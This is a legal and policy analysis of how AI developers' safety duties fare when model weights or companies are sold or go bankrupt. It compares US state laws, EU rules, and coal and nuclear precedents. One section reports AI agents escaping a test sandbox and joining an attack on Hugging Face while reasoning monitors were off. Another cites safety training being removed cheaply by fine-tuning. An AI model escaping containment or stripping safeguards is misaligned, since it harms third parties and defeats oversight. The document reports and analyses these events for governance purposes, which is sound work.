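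If OpenAI Group went bankrupt, a buyer of its weights would not take on its charter. The contract behind the safety committee's approval right would also be vulnerable, because a bankrupt company can ask the court for permission to stop performing many kinds of contract, which leaves the other side with a claim for money. A judge would probably struggle to put a monetary value on the lost power to halt a release. The nonprofit's right to approve asset sales might not survive either, since court approval largely replaces shareholder consent.

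Section 363(d) of the Bankruptcy Code protects charitable purposes by allowing a bankrupt nonprofit to sell property only in line with the ordinary law on transfers by nonprofits. It would not restrict a sale by OpenAI Group, which owns OpenAI's business and is an ordinary commercial company for this purpose. The attorneys general would have a much stronger objection to a sale if the nonprofit itself owned the models and went bankrupt.

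### Whether the nonprofit uses its powers

The day after the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model release and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases. His testimony suggests the committee does more than approve whatever the company proposes, though the public doesn't know which models it delayed or for how long.

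Not For Private Gain (2026), a report from two advocacy groups, reviewed the conditions one by one that September. It rated OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with most of them, but "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty. Its main evidence was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. AI agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not been running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests.

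This is good evidence of poor safety practice but weak evidence of a breach. The duty applies to directors, and the public record doesn't show whether any director or committee member took part in these decisions, let alone with profit in mind. A regulator with power to demand documents could find out. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement.

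The September report's complaint about staffing is more persuasive. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the report found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's committee can halt a release.

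OpenAI does not appear to have answered the September report directly. It had already said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in August it announced new safeguards, an update to its safety framework and slower training in the meantime. In September it also met an outstanding condition of the agreement, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The nonprofit's other nine directors still serve on both boards.

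Lévesque argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that leading AI companies all end up favoring financial interests, whatever their legal structure. The two delays are a modest counterexample. A sale would be a harder test, because to refuse one the nonprofit would have to turn down money for itself as well as for investors.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued to enforce its founding promises. He argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by becoming a for-profit business. He wanted the for-profit company dismantled, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman removed from their posts, and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the gifts came with no conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

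In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune (2026), so the court never decided whether they had merit. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The dispute over timing shows why it is hard to enforce a promise that a company abandons in stages. Musk had three years to sue. OpenAI argued that the three-year period had started long before, since Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit began in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. A donor may have too little evidence of a breach at the first small change, but may miss the deadline by waiting for the decisive one.

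Attorneys general are better placed to bring this kind of case because they do not have to show that a gift came with conditions. California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring one. The 2025 agreement also gives California specific terms to enforce, so the state would not have to prove what OpenAI's founders promised a decade earlier.

### Anthropic's trust in a sale

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that was never a charity, has tried to protect its mission without an agreement with a state. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the board.

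The trust has only indirect control over a sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, the trust's share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and another special share will give the seven co-founders 50.1% of those votes. A merger normally needs approval from both the board and the stockholders. The directors elected by the trust could therefore refuse one, and so could the founders, but the trustees could not vote it down themselves. A sale of one model's weights would not ordinarily need a stockholder vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management, so they would depend on the directors to stop such a sale.

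The founders' share lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes rules under which a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was due to grow over time. The 2026 filing creates a class of shares for employees that votes only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, a buyer who won over both groups could overrule the trustees. Anthropic has no agreement like OpenAI's that would require it to warn a state official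 first.

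## California, New York and the European Union: who is the developer after a sale

California and New York put the main safety duties for advanced AI on the company that trained a model. The European Union puts them on the company that developed a model and released it on the European market. A company that buys a finished model and changes nothing doesn't clearly fit either description, so the duties may stay with the seller or fall on nobody. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a clause that made the buyer responsible, but dropped it the next year.

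### California: who trained the model

California's *SB 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner.

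Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these large developers.

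The reportable incidents are extreme, and include a developer losing control of a model and someone being injured as a result, or harm from the kind of risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A chatbot's bad advice to one user about mixing medicines would not count.

In a share sale, the acquired company has still trained its models, so it remains a frontier developer. The sale can add duties, because the new owner's revenue now counts. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys a start-up that has $100 million in revenue and has trained a frontier model, the start-up has to publish a framework and comply with it, from the following calendar year at the latest. If a large company instead sells its AI laboratory to a small investor, the laboratory may eventually lose those extra duties even though it has the same models and staff.

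SB 53 has no clause about selling a model. A company that buys only the weights has not trained the model, so if it is new to AI, it owes none of a frontier developer's duties, however powerful the model is.

The gap is smaller if the buyer already trains frontier models. Such a buyer is already a frontier developer and has to report incidents involving "its frontier models", which on an ordinary reading should include a model it has bought. A sale to Google would therefore probably leave the model covered, while a sale to a newly formed company like Character.AI's buyer would not.

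The answer is less certain if the buyer trains the model further. The definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold, and the most natural reading includes only the buyer's own computation. Under that reading, if the seller used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the buyer could add 10²⁵, enough to change the model's behavior considerably, without becoming a frontier developer.

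The attorney general could argue for a wider reading, because SB 53 adds the computation used in later modifications to that of the original training run, and because the legislature asked courts to construe the Act liberally. But the provision on adding computation refers to modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It seems designed to stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one model's training into smaller stages.

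By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It could recommend extending them to buyers, although the legislature mainly asked it to keep the definitions current as the technology changes.

### The seller's framework and incident reports

A company that sells a model is still a frontier developer, because it "has trained" one. Whether it must still report incidents involving that model is less clear and depends on the meaning of "its" frontier models. If these are the models it trained, the duty continues, but the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, which a seller without the model may never do. If these are the models it owns, the duty ended with the sale, and a buyer that has trained no models did not take it on.

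The buyer could still report an incident voluntarily, because California's reporting system is open to the public. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's.

A buyer also has to ask the seller for copies of past reports, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. A careful buyer would make receiving them a condition of the sale.

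The seller's framework does not pass to the buyer, but it can affect the sale. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its framework while the framework is in force, which makes the voluntary promises in it enforceable. If the developer has promised a certain level of security for a dangerous model's weights, selling them to a buyer with weaker security could break that promise and therefore the law.

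The seller can get around this by revising the framework first. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may be after the sale closes. A new owner of the whole company could do the same. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors. The new owner could not drop any of these subjects, but it could set the thresholds higher. In any case, a $1 million penalty would do little to discourage the sale of a model worth hundreds of millions.

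Selling an unreleased model could also require the seller to publish a report on it under SB 53. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which appears to cover handing the weights to a buyer. The report would be due by the time of the handover, and a large developer would have to include summaries of its risk assessments. The definition excludes giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a buyer that planned to finish the training could argue that no report was due.

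The framework duty also ends for a seller that stays in existence but whose revenue falls far enough, because the revenue test covers only the previous year. If the seller sells its models in March 2027 and earns little afterwards, it could stop being a large frontier developer in January 2028, or in January 2029 if its 2027 revenue still exceeded $500 million.

### New York: the clause that made the buyer responsible

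New York's RAISE Act originally dealt with sales directly. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computation for such models. If that person transferred full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and owed the duties from then on, even if it had never trained a model.

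Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article defines frontier developers in the same words as California's law and omits the clause about recipients.

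| Version of the RAISE Act | Does a buyer of all rights become the developer? | Must anyone tell the state about a change of owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in June 2025 | Yes | No |
| Amended in March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | No, unless it meets the definition itself | Yes |

New York may have dropped its clause about recipients simply because it copied California's text, which had none, and not because lawmakers rejected the clause on its merits. The clause was part of the definition of "large developer". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this definition, which was based on spending on computation, with one based on revenue.

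The lost clause also had a weakness, because it applied only if the seller kept no rights at all. A seller that kept permission to use the model for its own research would have remained the developer. If that seller then dissolved, the model would have had no responsible developer, as might happen under the current law. A licence like the one Google took from Character.AI would not have triggered the clause either.

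The amended law instead requires information about owners. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It has to renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially. The statement must give:

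- the developer's names and addresses
- everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, or at least 50% if it or its ultimate parent is publicly traded
- for private companies, anyone who held 5% or more in the past five years
- people whom the state can contact

These rules work fairly well for a share sale. The same company still owns the model, but a new controlling shareholder is surely a material change. If a company like SpaceX bought a developer like xAI after 1 January, New York would find out from the developer's new statement.

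The statement requirements work less well for a sale of the weights. The duty to renew a statement falls on a large frontier developer, so it no longer applies to a seller with no other frontier models, and it doesn't reach a buyer that has trained no models. The state can argue that the buyer must file, because the section on penalties covers "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a required statement. But the buyer has the better argument, because the section requires statements only from large frontier developers. The penalty is also small, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

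Even a complete filing would only show New York who owns the model. It would not require the buyer to report incidents, which frontier developers must do within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

Hochul's signing memo for the original bill somewhat supports the view that the trainer's reporting duty continues after others take over. It allows a developer that reports on a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" to describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This allowance makes sense only if developers sometimes report on models that other companies have changed. But the memo qualifies its reference to such a report with "if any", so it does not settle whether the developer must make one.

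The office within New York's Department of Financial Services that will run the RAISE Act can write rules to implement it and consider further reporting requirements. It could probably require a seller to name the buyer and give the buyer the seller's safety records. It probably could not expand the Act's definition of a frontier developer to cover the buyer, because a regulator ordinarily cannot change a definition enacted by the legislature.

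### SB 1047's clause on corporate structures

An earlier California bill would have dealt with a different way of avoiding liability, in which a group of companies arranges itself so that the one that breaks the law has no money. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a court had to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly liable if it found two things:

1. In setting up their corporate structure, the companies took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
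2. As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction under the bill.

SB 1047's test would have been easier to meet than ordinary rules on piercing the corporate veil, such as Nevada's. The attorney general would have needed to show only that an unreasonable plan to limit liability got in the way of enforcement.

The clause would not have helped much against an ordinary sale. It covered affiliates, so it would not have applied to an unrelated buyer like Smirks and Pangs. It applied to the attorney general's lawsuits under the bill, not to private claims by injured users. And because of the word "unreasonably", a company could have argued that it had separated its businesses for tax or financing reasons, as many companies do.

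Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, copied the clause almost word for word, but the clause was gone from the bill by June. SB 53 does not have it either. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it relies on transparency.

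SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, but it does not make affiliates share the developer's duties. A large developer could transfer its weights to a sister company that has trained nothing, and the sister company would not be a frontier developer. The attorney general would have to argue that the two companies were one business, or that the developer still controlled the model.

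### The EU AI Act: who put the model on the market

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, for example through an app, a download or a cloud service.

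The acquired company remains the provider after a share sale. If a company buys weights that the seller has already released in Europe, the seller is probably still the provider because it made them available first. After release, a provider must still keep its technical documents up to date and, for the most powerful models, assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, but a seller that no longer has the weights can do little of this.

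A buyer that releases the model in Europe for the first time, however, would probably count as its provider. The Commission's guidance already treats a company that builds a model into its product as the model's provider if the original developer had clearly excluded the EU market. The case looks even clearer for a buyer that launches such a model under its own name.

Under article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name or trademark on a system already on the market or substantially modifies it. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information. A buyer that acquires the seller's brand and keeps using it is arguably covered too, because the trademark now belongs to the buyer. The Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models. A company that renames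 a model it has bought could be its provider under the Act's general definition, but it could argue that the model was already on the market.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as training the original did. Even then, its documentation has to cover only the changes. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

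This threshold can give a different answer from California's:

| Computation for the original model | Computation the buyer adds | Frontier developer in California? | Provider in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No, because a third is 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes, because a third is 2 × 10²⁵ |

If the buyer can't find out or estimate how much computation the seller used, perhaps because the seller went bankrupt and lost its records, the Commission's fallback threshold for the most powerful models is a third of 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the fallback would make the threshold about 30 times lower. A buyer therefore has a reason to get the records while the seller still has them.

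Neither threshold is a good measure of danger. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove a model's safeguards, need very little computation. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A buyer could do that to a model it has acquired and stay far below both thresholds. It might still owe duties as a chatbot operator, under the state laws that apply to Character.AI's buyer or the AI Act's separate rules for finished systems.

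Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents available to regulators for ten years. Each EU country must also decide how the documents will stay available if a provider based there goes bankrupt or closes before then. This is one of the few provisions in any AI law that deals with a developer's failure. It preserves evidence but doesn't make anyone responsible for monitoring the system.

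For general-purpose models, the Act provides a partial substitute by requiring developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documents for ten years. An American developer's documents could therefore outlast the developer, although the Act doesn't provide for paying the representative once the developer is gone.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its most consequential change was postponing the duties for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Articles 18 and 25 belong to that part of the Act, so they will presumably also apply later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also mentions lighter requirements for some kinds of business and new prohibited practices, neither of which obviously changes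 who counts as a provider. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### EU product liability from 9 December 2026

Injured people can seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. EU countries must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As with strict products liability in the United States, liability does not depend on carelessness. The directive covers software, so a claimant would not have to argue, as Megan Garcia did in Florida, that a chatbot is a product.

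The directive can make a buyer liable in two ways. A company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its own name or trademark on it is liable as the manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is also liable as a manufacturer. A modification is generally substantial if it changes what the product does in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

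This test suits AI models better than a threshold based on computation. A buyer that spent 20 cents removing a chatbot's safeguards could be liable as its manufacturer, but spending millions to improve its French probably would not make a buyer liable as one. Gomes says that deployers of modified models bear this liability, which is slightly too broad, because a business that merely uses a model someone else has modified is not its manufacturer.

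Suppose the start-up in the medicine example had released its chatbot in Germany in January 2027 and sold it in March. A user hurt in February could claim against the start-up, and a user hurt in June could claim against the buyer if the buyer ran the chatbot under its own brand or had substantially modified it. A buyer liable only because it modified the chatbot could defend itself by proving that the defect was unrelated to the modification.

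Neither rule makes the buyer pay for the February injury. The user normally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and no more than ten years after the product went on the market. A start-up can easily disappear within that time. If this one has dissolved, the directive allows but does not require EU countries to compensate the user through a new or existing scheme, preferably one that public money does not fund.

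If the start-up had released the chatbot in 2025, the previous directive would generally apply rather than the new rules, and lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. A buyer that substantially modified the chatbot and supplied it in 2027 would be subject to the new rules for the modified version.

### The three buyers compared

| Law | Buyer of the company's shares | Buyer of the weights alone | Buyer who trains the model further |
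|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The acquired company keeps its duties, and the owner's revenue can add more | No duties, unless it is already a frontier developer | Probably has duties only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, and a large developer must file a new disclosure statement | As in California; it is unclear who, if anyone, must file | As in California |
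| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The acquired company remains the provider | Probably not the provider, unless it is the first to release the model in the EU | Provider if it uses more than a third of the original computation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The acquired company remains liable | Liable for products it supplies under its own name | Also liable if the change is substantial |

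The United States government could override the two state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but removed it from that summer's budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

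California and New York have both prepared for federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Regulators in both states can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Neither state requires such a standard to cover companies that buy models. If Congress copied the states' definition of a frontier developer and overrode the rest of their laws, a buyer that had trained no models would be exempt nationwide, and New York might lose its right to be notified of the sale.

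## Coal mines, oil wells and nuclear plants: duties secured before a sale

Mines, oil wells and nuclear reactors stay dangerous long after they stop earning money, so governments have had to plan for owners that sell them or go bankrupt. In US coal mining and nuclear power, owners need a regulator's approval to transfer a permit or licence and have to secure money for the clean-up in advance. Where these protections failed or were missing, courts had to decide whether a clean-up duty survived a bankruptcy.

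### When a clean-up order is only a debt

William Kovacs ran a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. The state sued over pollution, and in 1979 Kovacs agreed to a court order to remove the waste, stop polluting and pay $75,000 for harm to wildlife. When he didn't comply, Ohio had a court appoint a receiver, an outsider who took over the site and Kovacs's other property to get the waste cleaned up. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy, which cancels most debts.

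In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Kovacs's bankruptcy cancelled his clean-up duty too. By taking over the site, Ohio had in effect turned its clean-up order into a debt. Kovacs no longer controlled the site, and Ohio's lawyer conceded that the state wanted only money from him.

The Court did not extend this to the ban on further pollution. It also said anyone in possession of the site, including someone who bought it from a bankruptcy trustee, must obey Ohio's environmental laws. A buyer would owe that duty because it held the site, whether or not it was liable as the seller's successor.

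Apex Oil tried to extend the ruling. Its corporate predecessor had owned a refinery that left millions of gallons of oil under Hartford, Illinois, and fumes were entering houses. The government obtained an order requiring Apex to clean up the oil. Apex no longer refined oil and would have to pay a contractor about $150 million, so it argued that the order was a debt that its 1980s bankruptcy had cancelled.

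Posner (2009), in *United States of America v. Apex Oil Company, Inc*, rejected the argument that a duty is a debt because it costs money to perform, since almost every court order costs something to obey. A duty is a debt only if the party enforcing it could demand money instead of performance. Otherwise it continues after bankruptcy, however much it costs. The pollution statute in this case let the government demand a clean-up but not payment.

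The same test would divide an AI developer's obligations roughly like this:

| Obligation | Could its holder demand money instead? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An injured user's claim | Yes | Debt |
| Penalties for past violations | Yes | Debt |
| An order to delete a model | No, unless the statute allows payment instead | Continuing duty |
| A statutory duty to report incidents | No | Continuing duty |
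| A contract right to halt a release | Perhaps, as damages | Unclear |

If a state wiped the developer's servers itself and sent the company a bill, the bill would be a debt.

Apex also argued that the rule would backfire. It said that if it had known about the $150 million cleanup cost when it went bankrupt, it would have liquidated, leaving nobody to do the cleanup. Posner accepted that this would sometimes happen, but noted that the government apparently thought the rule left it better off on balance.

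One federal appeals court had sided with the polluter in a similar case in 1988. The Supreme Court declined to review *Apex*, which the law firm Weil describes as continuing a trend that included a 1993 Third Circuit ruling. In that case, a company still had to deal with waste it had left on a site, even though its lease had ended four years earlier. Third Circuit rulings bind the Delaware court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy.

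A continuing duty does little good if the company sells everything valuable and has no money left to perform it. In October 2025 Pennsylvania and Maryland objected to the bankruptcy plan of the coal miner KTRV because it did not address water treatment and restoration at unsold mines, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Environmental Agencies Oppose Coal Miner Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). The states said the plan could not cancel these duties.

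### Abandoning dangerous property

A bankruptcy trustee, who gathers and sells a failed company's property for its creditors, can abandon property that is worthless or costs more to keep than it would bring in. Quanta Resources processed waste oil in New York and New Jersey. It left about 470,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, which are highly toxic and carcinogenic, in deteriorating containers. The trustee could not sell the New York site and abandoned it, removing the 24-hour guard and shutting down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million decontaminating the site.

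In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". Before allowing abandonment, the bankruptcy judge must set conditions that adequately protect the public. In a footnote, the Court called this exception to the trustee's abandonment power narrow, limiting it to laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm" and excluding speculative future violations. Some later courts have let trustees abandon polluted land that posed no immediate danger.

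Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought it would almost always be enough for the trustee to warn the authorities, who could then step in. He also suspected that the states wanted to protect their budgets as well as the public. If the trustee had to spend the estate's money on a clean-up, the states would in effect be paid before other creditors, a priority that Congress had not given them. The majority did not decide whether New York could recover its $2.5 million.

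Canada's Supreme Court ruled 5–2 in 2019 that money from selling a bankrupt company's sites had to go to cleaning up its wells before its creditors were paid. Redwater, an Alberta company with more than a hundred wells, pipelines and other facilities, went bankrupt in 2015, when most of its wells were dry. Its trustee wanted to sell the productive sites for the creditors and disown the rest, but the court did not allow it to disown the useless wells. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2019), dismantling them was a duty to the public and nearby landowners rather than a debt, so it fell outside the order in which creditors are paid.

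Clean-up therefore comes ahead even of secured creditors, such as banks with a claim on particular property (Stewart McKelvey, *Supreme Court Rules Bankrupt Companies Cannot Walk Away From Their Environmental Liabilities*, 2019). This gives banks a reason to check a company's clean-up costs before lending to it. Norton Rose Fulbright (2019) thought regulators in other industries could probably use the ruling. In dissent, Justice Côté argued that federal bankruptcy law allowed the trustee to walk away, and that the provincial orders were ordinary claims. In either country, clean-up can be paid for only out of what the company still has.

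### Reclamation bonds and permit transfers

Since 1977, US law has tried to secure the money for restoring coal mines before digging starts. The U.S. Code's *Performance bonds* requires a company to file a reclamation bond before it gets a mining permit. The bond must cover the regulator's cost of restoring the land if the company fails to, and the regulator must adjust the amount as the expected cost changes. Usually a separate company called a surety guarantees payment, or the miner deposits cash or government bonds.

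The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* also gives the miner up to 90 days to replace the bond if the surety fails. If the miner doesn't replace it, it must stop extracting coal and begin restoring the land.

A sale of the permit goes like this, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer, assignment, or sale of permit rights*:

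1. The buyer applies to the regulator, gives details of its finances and legal compliance, and advertises the application in a local newspaper.
2. People whom the transfer might harm can comment.
3. The buyer files its own bond or takes over the seller's.
4. The regulator decides whether the buyer is eligible and, if so, can approve the transfer in writing.
5. The buyer takes on the seller's restoration duties.

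The last step reverses the usual rule for asset sales.

The main weakness is self-bonding. Regulators can accept a company's own promise to pay, with no surety or deposit, if it has a history of solvency. Such a promise loses most of its value when the company goes bankrupt, which is when the regulator needs it. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put outstanding self-bonds at $3.86 billion during a wave of coal bankruptcies. Slides from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy list what three companies promised Wyoming in bankruptcy deals:

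| Company | Restoration liabilities | Amount promised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $67 million | 16% |
| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | $790 million | $127 million | 16% |

These figures show only how much of the restoration the state had secured, not how much the companies eventually did. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal bonds of all kinds in 2017. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. Federal rules still allowed self-bonding in July 2026.

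### How coal companies shed their duties

Some coal companies moved their obligations into weaker companies before any bankruptcy. In *Bankruptcy as Bailout*, Macey and Salovaara (2019) used securities filings and reorganization agreements to estimate that four of the largest US coal companies shed almost $5.2 billion in environmental and retiree obligations between 2012 and 2017, or 22% of all the debt they discharged.

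Peabody started the practice in 2007 by spinning off a subsidiary, Patriot Coal. Patriot received 13% of Peabody's coal reserves but 40% of its health-care obligations, along with $233 million in clean-up costs. The next year Patriot took on 12% of the assets of another miner, Arch, and 97% of Arch's retiree and health-care liabilities. Patriot then had more than $2 billion in obligations that the two larger companies had incurred. It went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015, and the bankruptcies wiped out these obligations.

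When Peabody went bankrupt in 2016, it put hundreds of millions of dollars in environmental obligations into its subsidiary Gold Fields. Gold Fields had about $6 million in assets to meet claims of almost $13 billion, at least $745 million of them environmental.

A rule like Canada's would not have solved this problem, because priority over other creditors is worth nothing if the company has no assets. Macey and Salovaara would combine priority with stronger fraudulent-transfer law that covers older transfers, more accurate valuations, and a check that any successor company is financially viable. They concede that none of these is enough by itself. The viability check resembles the one coal regulators already make when a permit is transferred, but it would also apply when a company reorganizes.

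Even the transfer rules worked badly when no solvent buyer wanted the mines. ProPublica reports that Blackjewel became the sixth-largest US coal producer partly by acquiring mines that had gone bankrupt. Blackjewel itself went bankrupt in July 2019, and claims against it were later estimated at $7.5 billion. In 2021 a bankruptcy agreement let it abandon more than 30 permits in Kentucky and gave it six months to find buyers for about 170 others in four states, according to Inside Climate News' *A Bankruptcy Judge Lets Blackjewel Shed Coal Mine Responsibilities*.

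Some of those transfers stalled because the buyers had not obtained bonds. The rule had kept out buyers that couldn't guarantee the clean-up, but it left the mines with a seller that couldn't guarantee it either. Mary Cromer (2021) of the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, which represented citizens' groups in the case, expected that some permits would never transfer and that conditions at the mines would keep getting worse in the meantime. She thought revoking the permits would be better, although the sureties and Kentucky's reclamation fund would then bear the cost.

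### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants are subject to stricter versions of the same protections. The Atomic Energy Act bars an owner from transferring a reactor licence, directly or indirectly, without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An indirect transfer includes a change in who controls the licence holder, so a buyer can't avoid review by acquiring the owner's shares. TTAM avoided the genetic-privacy laws in the 23andMe sale by buying a subsidiary, but that would not work with a reactor. The Act also covers involuntary transfers, so a transfer in bankruptcy needs consent too.

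The NRC checks that the buyer has the technical skill and the money to run the plant. The buyer normally has to estimate the plant's operating costs for five years and show how it will pay them, unless it is a utility whose prices a regulator sets to cover its costs.

Owners must also provide money for decommissioning, which means removing the plant from service and reducing its radioactivity enough to end the licence. Most use a trust fund that is separate from their other assets and outside their control. When a plant is sold, the fund usually goes with it. If the owner goes bankrupt, its creditors can't simply divide the fund among themselves, whereas a coal regulator with a self-bond has to seek payment alongside the mining company's other creditors.

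The fund can still run short if its investments do badly or the work costs more than expected. The NRC's minimum also leaves out the costs of managing spent fuel and demolishing buildings that aren't radioactive. Some owners can rely partly on a parent company's guarantee, which has the same weakness as a self-bond if the whole group fails.

### What carries over to model weights

Requiring a regulator's consent before a sale might suit model weights better than coal mines. Blackjewel's mines deteriorated while it looked for buyers. If a regulator blocked a sale of weights, the seller could cheaply store them on an encrypted drive with no internet connection, or delete them. Creditors would lose income because models go out of date quickly, but the danger would not grow. Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier developers gives anyone the power to block a sale. Any rule that did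 would also need to cover changes of control, as the nuclear rule does.

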